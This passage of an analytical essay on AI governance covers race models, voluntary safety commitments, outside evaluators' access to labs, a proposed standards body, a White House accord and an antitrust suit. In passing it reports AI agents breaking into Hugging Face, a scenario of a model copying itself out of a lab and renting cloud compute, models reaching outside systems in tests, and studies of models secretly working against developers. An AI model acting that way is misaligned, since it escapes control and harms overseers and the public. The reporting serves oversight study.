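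By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth giving only if the range of possible thresholds is less than about 16 chips wide, so halving the range from 100 chips to 50 would not be enough. In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that players behaved very differently above and below a certain width. If AI is similar, research that narrows estimates of where danger begins may do little for cooperation until those estimates are quite precise.

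In the 2012 results, cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was, but players who knew the threshold and not the size of the loss cooperated about as well as those who knew both. Mengesha cites this work as evidence that either kind of uncertainty makes cooperation collapse, but the results support this only for uncertainty about the threshold's location. Experts cannot say which AI model would cause a catastrophe, and this may matter more than their disagreement about how bad one would be.

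### A registry of response plans

Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies, such as a model that copies itself out of a lab but fails to improve itself further, or a cyberattack that spreads to the safety systems of biology laboratories. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what evidence would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and overlaps. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. A minimal version would need only the scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

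The registry would be most useful in emergencies that nobody wants to prolong. If an AI agent breaks out of a lab and starts renting computers from a cloud provider, the lab and the provider both want to stop it, so neither has a reason to lie in its plan. Each also benefits from knowing in advance whom the other will call and what it will shut down.

A lab may file a plan to stop training a profitable model and then carry on training it. Mengesha proposes two kinds of incentive to act on such plans. Good plans could earn lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power, and participants could post bonds that they would forfeit if they did not act when the triggers in their own plans were met. The rewards give a lab a reason to write a good plan but not to carry it out, and Mengesha acknowledges that organisations may file detailed plans they have neither the ability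 nor the intention to carry out.

The bond addresses this problem but creates others. If the authority detects only half of all failures to act, the bond again has to be more than twice what acting would cost the lab. A lab that sets its own trigger can also protect its bond by setting the trigger very high. Posting a bond also gives the lab less reason to look for evidence that the trigger has been met. The panel would therefore need to set minimum triggers, and someone other than the lab would need to look for the evidence.

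The climate experiments also support the registry less than Mengesha suggests. The registry would show participants how others intend to respond, but Barrett and Dannenberg's players could see one another's pledges and still failed, because they did not know the threshold for the €15 loss. A trigger that all labs adopted would at least give them a known threshold. But crossing it would not automatically cause a loss, so a penalty would have to serve that purpose. Mengesha lists the bond as one incentive among several, but most of the plan depends on it when promises are costly.

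Mengesha responds to complaints about enforcement by arguing that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, since institutions need time to learn. This argument is persuasive for emergency drills but less so for promises to stop training, where a filed plan that nobody enforces could reassure rivals and the public without good reason.

### Models of an AI race

The Anh Han, Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues have studied penalties of this kind with evolutionary game theory, in which actors copy whoever is doing better. *To Regulate or Not* (Han and colleagues, 2020) models developers racing for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and advances one step per round. An unsafe developer skips them and moves faster, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains with probability *r*.

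Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is worth 100 per round to a lone safe developer. Payoffs are per round, so finishing sooner is worth more. Leaving out the smaller costs and earnings along the way, a developer gets:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 150 × (1 − *r*) | 75 × (1 − *r*) |

Two safe developers earn 50 each and two unsafe ones earn 75 × (1 − *r*) each, so the safe pair does better when *r* is above 33 per cent. But if half the population is safe and half unsafe, safe developers earn 25 on average and unsafe ones 112.5 × (1 − *r*), so safe behaviour spreads only if *r* is above 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, everybody would be better off if all were safe, but imitation leads them to race. This is a free-riding game when *r* is up to 67 per cent, and an assurance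 game above that, because a developer facing a safe rival then does better to be safe too.

Real people may not respond to risk as predictably as simulated developers do. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, which differed from the model in some ways, a higher maximum risk did not make players more careful.

The 2020 model assumes that every developer can meet and imitate every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2022) places developers on networks instead. Networks in which every developer had the same number of ties made little difference. When a few developers had very many ties and most had few, safe behaviour survived under many more of the conditions in which it benefits everybody.

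The usual explanation for results like this is that well-connected actors, or hubs, set an example that many others copy. An unsafe hub soon faces unsafe rivals and earns less when its neighbours copy it, while a safe hub earns more and becomes a better example. Cimpeanu and colleagues concluded that a regulator could influence the whole population by concentrating on a few well-connected developers. These developers resemble Siegel's opinion leaders, except that their own success or failure persuades their followers.

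*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-regulation in AI Development* (Han and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of using penalties. The first, punishing all unsafe behaviour, can backfire when the risk is low, because developers give up speed that would have benefited them. The second lets developers choose whether to pledge safety, and punishes only those who pledge and then cut corners. Han and colleagues found that the second approach led to good outcomes at every level of risk they considered, whether other developers or an institution imposed the penalty.

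The table shows roughly when this works. If *r* is 50 per cent, two safe developers get 50 each, while one that breaks its pledge when its rival stays safe gets 75. A penalty above 25 removes the incentive to break the pledge if breaches are always detected, but the penalty must exceed 50 if only half are detected. A developer could also refuse to pledge, but if its rival then races too, it gets only 37.5. So the scheme needs both a penalty and developers who develop safely only if their rivals have pledged. If *r* is 20 per cent, two unsafe developers get 60 each, more than two safe ones, so neither has a reason to pledge.

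Like Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, these models leave out harm to anyone except the developers. The developers know *r*, which Barrett and Dannenberg's players did not, and they decide by imitation, without boards, investors or lawyers. The models also assume that someone can detect and punish a broken pledge, but voluntary commitments between real labs have rarely provided a way to do so.

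### The Seoul commitments

The largest trial of voluntary commitments so far began in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in February 2025, setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

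The 20 companies made these promises together, but each chose its own thresholds, no promise depended on another company's, and the text contained no penalty for breaking one.

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety policy in 2025. METR's list of published policies also had 12 companies on it at the end of that year, all of them among the 20 Seoul signatories. The other eight signatories had no published policy. xAI had produced only a draft by the deadline. It said the final version would follow within three months, but publishing it took about six.

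Anyone can spot a breach of this part of the commitments by looking for the document, but breaches of the rest are harder to establish. In August 2025 *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and publishing details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was honouring them, and no one had the job of deciding who was right.

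Companies have also changed their promises. Anthropic earlier promised to stop if it could not make its models safe enough. The 2026 version of its policy, as thezvi describes it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. Anthropic still promises to publish regular risk reports and to give its leaders and board a veto over major advances, but it can change the policy at any time. Thezvi calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

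Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes this change in a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of Encode, along with Anthropic's draft of a federal bill that would override parts of state AI laws. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including supporting SB 53 and delaying one of its models. Both lists can be accurate. A lab may be willing to make sacrifices for safety and still refuse to stop while its rivals continue, in which case the old promise was never credible and the new policy is more honest. But a lab that will stop only if others do should specify how many others and what they must do. Otherwise, rivals can't know how to meet the condition, and outsiders can't tell when the lab has broken its word.

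OpenAI kept a published policy but reorganised the people behind it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the team was the third safety team the company had taken apart. Signatories of the Seoul text promised to assign responsibilities and sufficient resources to safety. Whether the reorganisation broke that promise depends on whether the work continued elsewhere in the company, which only insiders can judge.

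A shared safety commitment does not bind companies that never signed it. In December 2025, for example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3.2 model without mentioning safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the company might have run tests without reporting them, and that outsiders could not tell. It added that American labs could use this silence to argue for cutting corners themselves.

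Dasdan cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities can manage a common resource when the group is small, its boundaries are clear, members can monitor one another and penalties rise with repeated offences. The Seoul signatories were few and publicly known, but they had no monitor and no penalties. Since January 2026, SB 53 has closed some of this gap by requiring the largest developers to publish safety policies. Monitoring what labs do internally has proved harder to arrange.

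### Evaluators inside the labs

Unless a law requires access, outsiders can check an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, so verification depends on a relationship that the lab controls. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, and the other three concerned Chinese models that anyone could download.

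Organisations in such a network can share a little information or a great deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based on a single document, Anthropic's internal account of the risk that its models might pursue aims of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but they found the company's evidence far from adequate to rule out misaligned aims.

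The same month, Anthropic began giving METR much closer access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR is allowed to criticise in public. Other evaluators start with less access and need approval to publish.

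Closer access does not guarantee that the public learns more. In November METR published a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used internal data and staff interviews to examine how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Its main conclusions are public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

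McCandlish's argument is reasonable, since a safety report that helped rivals accelerate would defeat its purpose. But as a result, METR's study was published without most of its evidence, even though METR had more information for it than for the review that was published in full. Readers of the study have to take more on trust, so METR's independence matters more as its access improves.

OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November 2026, give narrower access to four organisations: METR; Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models for safety; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

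| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the staff they interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of models' behaviour | Six weeks at first; no published results on models used only inside the company |
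| Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

In September Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such arrangements, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

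Interviews matter because staff know where the weak points are. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Employees may also be cautious because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information with outside collaborators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the July breach. He said that Altman had overpromised in September and that the company wanted to withdraw the promise quietly.

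Investigators can lack time as well as access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that those investigators, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, had six days on site in total. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

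Thezvi welcomed the November agreements as useful research by good organisations, but noted that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A rival deciding whether to hold back needs to verify this most. For example, Apollo could find no sign that a model works against its developers and still not learn whether OpenAI had skipped a test it promised to run.

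### Access and independence

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though labs give it free access to their models and credits for using them. Anthropic's standard, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. These rules address financial ties better than social ones. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

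Gyges also rejects the comparison Amodei drew with bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. Gould's problem applies here too, because METR would lose the access that makes it useful if it carried out a threat to leave.

METR's record is some evidence that it has not become too friendly with the labs it evaluates. In May 2026, it concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR more access later that year. The company also changed its threshold for automated AI research before its next report (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026). METR reviewed that report in November and agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's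 early-warning line (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). An evaluator afraid of losing access would have had good reason not to say so.

A good record does not replace a right of access, because nobody can tell how Anthropic would respond to a finding that threatened a major release. Labs have also kept control over what the public hears. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant", which left the company to decide what was relevant.

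Using several evaluators helps only if their work overlaps. OpenAI's four assessors mostly examine different things, so if one misses a problem, the other three are unlikely to find it. Two evaluators with separate funders and access to the same records could check each other. A government-appointed evaluator that the lab could not dismiss could also serve as a check. Either arrangement would expose more of a lab's secrets to more people, which is the reason labs give for limiting access. But an evaluator checking a promise to slow down may not need most of those secrets. A rival mainly needs to know how much computing power the lab is using for training and whether it ran the tests it promised, and an evaluator could report both without revealing how the models work.

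## Agreements among competing labs

Rival labs may not be free to promise one another that they will slow down, even though an evaluator can check whether a lab is keeping such a promise. In the United States, competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. The leading American labs still spent much of 2026 discussing a slower pace and a common standards body, and in September six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump.

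### Who runs a network

*Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) describes three ways organisations can govern a network. The members can share the work and decide everything together, without separate staff. One member, often the largest, can lead and coordinate the others. Or the members can set up a separate body whose only job is to run the network.

Provan and Kenis argued that four conditions determine which form works best.

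| | Shared among members | Led by one member | Run by a separate body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Most members trust one another | Members trust the leader more than one another | Moderate |
| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| Need for central skills | Low | Moderate | High |

Under shared governance, all members have to deal with one another, so distrust between any two can delay everyone. A leader whom both sides trust can work around this. Central skills are those the network needs as a whole but individual members may lack. Among rival labs, one such skill would be testing each lab's models without passing on its secrets.

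Provan and Kenis offered these as propositions and did not test them in the paper. They based their theory mainly on research into public and nonprofit services, where organizations have less to gain from one another's failures than labs do.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum has its own director and staff, so it counts as a separate body in Provan and Kenis's scheme, although its members fund and control it.

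The Frontier Model Forum's work has been modest and mostly technical. It set up a fund of more than $10 million with several charitable donors for independent safety research. It has published reports on how developers write safety policies and how they test models for biological and cyber risks. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their models. The members don't publish what they exchange, so outsiders can't tell how much they use the agreement.

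The four conditions are fairly favourable to this kind of work. Six companies are few enough to deal with one another directly, and none of them wants criminals to exploit its models. Sharing a warning requires some trust, but a lab that receives one gains little by misusing it, because its own models may have the same weakness. A slowdown would require much more trust and agreement on goals, and the Forum has no power to penalise a member that doesn't slow down.

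### Hassabis's proposal in July

By the end of June, Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause in an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for the most capable models. Labs would at first share new models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. It could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

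His model was FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation funded by US brokerage firms that writes and enforces rules for them. FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires most brokerages that deal with the public to belong to it, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

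Hassabis's proposal was popular with his rivals. Peers's *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who praised it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stricter, a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compared his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration. The lab leaders agreed that the US should set the terms and that the rules should cover only the most powerful models, but they disagreed about whether the government should have the final say.

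*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report of 17 July that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then began discussing a standards body among themselves. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the talks were under way before Amodei publicly called for a slowdown on 12 September.

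Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Under his proposal, labs would keep training models but take long enough over each advance to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

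Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators close access, which Anthropic committed to do whatever its rivals did. In the second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third was coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

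Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours. By then Hassabis had given up running Google's AI work and was DeepMind's chair. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation.

Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. The labs could therefore do only what didn't require a new law or treaty.

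### The planned Standards Authority

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. The three had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) describes their alternative as a self-regulator without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

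The AI safety group planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had only a tentative name and did not appear to have launched by early December. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Provan and Kenis's conditions do not all favour the same form of governance for the plan. The need for central skills is high, because somebody has to judge auditors and handle confidential accident reports, and no lab would want a rival to do it. This favours a separate body. The three founding labs are few enough to share the work of governing, but they would then be judging one another's models. Leadership by one lab looks the least promising, since the other two would have to trust a competitor with their secrets.

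The separate body also needs moderately high agreement on goals. The founders probably agree that labs should test models and report accidents. Agreement would matter much more if the body had to tell one of them to delay a profitable model. So would the body's powers, which the companies have not set out. FINRA can end a brokerage's business, but a lab that left a voluntary body could keep selling its models.

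### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, those who attended but did not sign included Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

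The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised to put in place:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
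4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The Accord adds no legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding".

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. Each lab designs its own controls, and the auditor assesses only whether they operate "as intended", so a lab with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

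On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed dates with them, according to a White House statement reported by the Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance |

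These dates make some breaches easy to see, such as a company having no auditor on 1 January. But the auditors may start work a month before the companies have any minimum standards to apply. Each company also appears free to set its own minimum, just as the signatories of the Seoul commitments could set their own risk thresholds.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the Accord in November but also called for legislation. Besides audits and evaluators, he wanted it to include speed limits that would stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

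### The consumers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they want an order against the alleged slowdown and three times the damages they suffered. They want to represent other buyers as well. Their argument has three premises:

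1. The four companies agreed with one another to slow the improvement of their models.
2. The agreement restrains competition, because labs compete largely by improving their models.
3. Buyers lose by it, because they get worse products than they would otherwise have had.
4. Therefore the companies have broken section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade, and owe buyers damages.

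Defendants in federal court who waive formal service have 60 days to respond to a complaint, and large companies usually respond by asking the judge to dismiss the case. A lawsuit filed in mid-September would therefore normally still be at the motion-to-dismiss stage in early December. The responses discussed below are the ones the companies seem likely to give.

If a petrol station raises its price and the one across the road follows, neither has broken the Sherman Act unless they agreed to do it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need facts that suggest an agreement, because similar behaviour alone is not enough.

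The consumers rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, the other executives' replies were the acceptance, and the confirmation came on 15 September, when OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and the consumers treat this as proof that the companies knew the antitrust risk.

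The companies can reply that nobody agreed to anything definite. The public statements set no speed, date or limit, and asking for permission to hold a conversation does not prove that it took place. The weeks of work that Lehane mentioned could have been on the standards body, and reports of that project do not name SpaceX as a participant. Competitors may also lobby the government together for rules that would limit competition, a right the Supreme Court recognised in a 1961 case about railways and truckers. The claim that the companies made an agreement looks like the weakest part of the consumers' case, although internal records could strengthen it if the judge lets the case proceed.

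Agreements to slow innovation have led to antitrust cases before. In 1969 the US government accused car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI labs that agreed to slow down would say they were giving safety time to catch up, the opposite of what the car makers were accused of.

That defence has a poor record. In 1978 a professional society defended its ban on price competition among engineers by telling the Supreme Court that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether that was true, saying that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The consumers therefore don't need to show that the labs' fears are false, and they don't claim to.

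Common standards for testing are easier to defend under antitrust law. Courts usually weigh their benefits against any harm to competition, especially if the process is open and the companies that write the standards can't use them to shut out rivals. A standards body that certifies auditors therefore faces less legal risk than one that limits how fast labs can develop AI.

**Harm to buyers.** Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a service that would have been worth $22 without the slowdown. Over six months the loss is $12, or $36 after damages are tripled, and a million such subscribers could claim $36 million. It is hard to show how good the model would have been, and six days after the essay, a delay had hardly had time to affect any product. This objection is weaker against the request for a court order, because the consumers need to show only that a loss is threatened.

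### What a waiver would change

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, which Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), describes as permission for competing labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. How the waiver would affect the labs' incentives depends on which game, in the game-theory sense, they are in.

In the earlier assurance game, paying for safety was worth 4*p* − 3, so a lab paid if the chance *p* that its rival would pay was above 75 per cent. If acting together also exposes each lab to lawsuits with an expected cost of 0.5, paying is worth 3.5*p* − 3, and *p* has to be above 86 per cent. If the expected legal cost reaches 1, neither lab gains from joint restraint, even when it is certain that the other will pay. A waiver removes this cost and brings the threshold back to 75 per cent. In the free-riding game a waiver would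 not be enough, because each lab would still do better by leaving the restraint to its rival.

Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can also sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and those who carry them out have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment, but using it requires a formal finding by the attorney general and public notice. A letter from the Justice Department saying it does not intend to sue would be quicker to obtain, but it would not stop private plaintiffs such as these four consumers from suing.

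The provisions of the Accord that The Tribune quotes contain no exemption from antitrust law, and a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary statement. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval of a scheme gave the companies no immunity. Trump's signature may make regular meetings about safety standards look more legitimate, but it would not protect the companies if they used those meetings to agree on a slower pace.

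The labs do not need a waiver for most of what they promised in the Accord, because each company can hire an auditor without asking its rivals. They also would not need one if the government set the pace, since they would then be obeying a law. Amodei called regulation of every leading US lab the most effective method, partly because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate. A waiver matters most if the labs want to slow down together and the government neither requires nor organises it.

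### Entrenched incumbents

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would create a cartel, because established labs can afford evaluators and lawyers that new companies would struggle to pay for. It adds that rules might hamper the free, open models that compete with Anthropic's. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

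The labs reply that the rules they propose would cover only the most powerful models, which few new companies can afford to build. This addresses much of the worry about small firms. It is less reassuring for a company that is about to catch up, because that company would have to meet standards written by its three strongest competitors.

How far pacing protects the leaders also depends on who has to slow down. A voluntary slowdown by the leading labs alone could weaken their position by letting others catch up, whereas a compulsory slowdown that applied to every lab in proportion would keep the leaders in front. The objection that pacing protects the leaders is therefore stronger against a compulsory slowdown, although that would be the better way to prevent free riding. Publishing the standards in draft and giving outsiders seats on the authority's board would reduce the conflict of interest.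 Government approval of the authority's rules would reduce it further, but the labs failed to get that oversight.

### Promises without penalties

Many critics doubt that self-regulation can be enforced. Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that it was insufficient for AI. The Accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline, and each company chooses its own auditor. The American Conservative says that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract that large would give Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy.

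The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that public promises can have legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers from deception, might punish a lab that falsely tells the public it has certain safeguards. The institute, which generally favours limited government, also thinks that letting labs choose auditors without government licences avoids the common pitfalls of government licensing.

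This answer is reasonable for a definite promise, such as the one to hire an auditor by 31 December. It is weaker for a promise of "robust" controls, because a lab can argue about what the word means. The Commission would also have to discover a breach and choose to act. It would be doing so under a president who told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Cato Institute itself complains that the Accord leaves unclear when and how the government may step in.

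### Coordination or parallel response

Three labs held private talks about a standards body, and six companies signed the same text on the same day. Both are clear cases of coordination, although the White House brought the six companies together. The principles for responsible AI that King Charles launched in London on 4 December also had an outside convenor. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), Hassabis was their most prominent industry backer, and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others attended the launch.

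Much of the rest could have happened without any agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, so each had its own reason to tighten controls. They also all faced the same politicians and public alarm. But the Hugging Face breach cannot explain Hassabis's proposal, which he made a week before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Axios links the administration's new interest in regulation to an earlier scare over Anthropic's Mythos model.

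Labs can also copy one another without making a deal. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has an interest in believing this, but the job market that labs share could plausibly spread safety practices this way. Altman promised access for evaluators within hours of Amodei's promise, which also looks more like matching a rival than carrying out a joint plan.

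The list of companies that signed the Accord fits an invitation from the White House better than an agreement within the Frontier Model Forum, though the sample is tiny. Four of the six Forum members signed, but Microsoft and Amazon did not, and Nvidia and Musk's company signed without having been among those six. The labs also do not always act together. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, while Google and Meta did not.

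There is much less evidence that labs coordinate on speed. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, but a company could decide that alone. It would be better evidence if a lab held back a model because a rival had verifiably done the same, but none of these companies has publicly described doing so.

The labs' own statements are unlikely to settle whether they acted together. A lab has reason to emphasise its close work with rivals when it wants to reassure the public, but to insist in court that it made its decisions alone. The working group's records would be more informative, and the consumers' lawyers will probably ask for them if the case goes ahead.

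## Coalitions across borders

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI, according to El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*. Campaigners who fail to win support in Washington can still look for allies in other countries, and governments that host no leading lab can try to act together without the United States. Political scientists have studied such alliances since the 1990s, mainly in campaigns on human rights, weapons and the climate.

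### The boomerang pattern

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described how a group that its own government ignores can gain influence by going abroad. They called this the boomerang pattern:

1. A group asks its government to stop an abuse, and the government refuses to listen.
2. The group sends evidence of the abuse to allies in other countries.
3. The allies persuade their own governments, or an international organisation, to take up the case.
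4. Those governments or that organisation put pressure on the first government from outside.

Argentina's military rulers kidnapped and killed thousands of people after taking power in 1976, and relatives who went to the courts learned nothing. Argentine human rights groups passed testimony to foreign organisations such as Amnesty International, which sent a mission in 1976. The United States cut military aid, and in 1979 the regime let in investigators from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Disappearances fell sharply over the same period, although by then the regime had also crushed most of its armed opponents.

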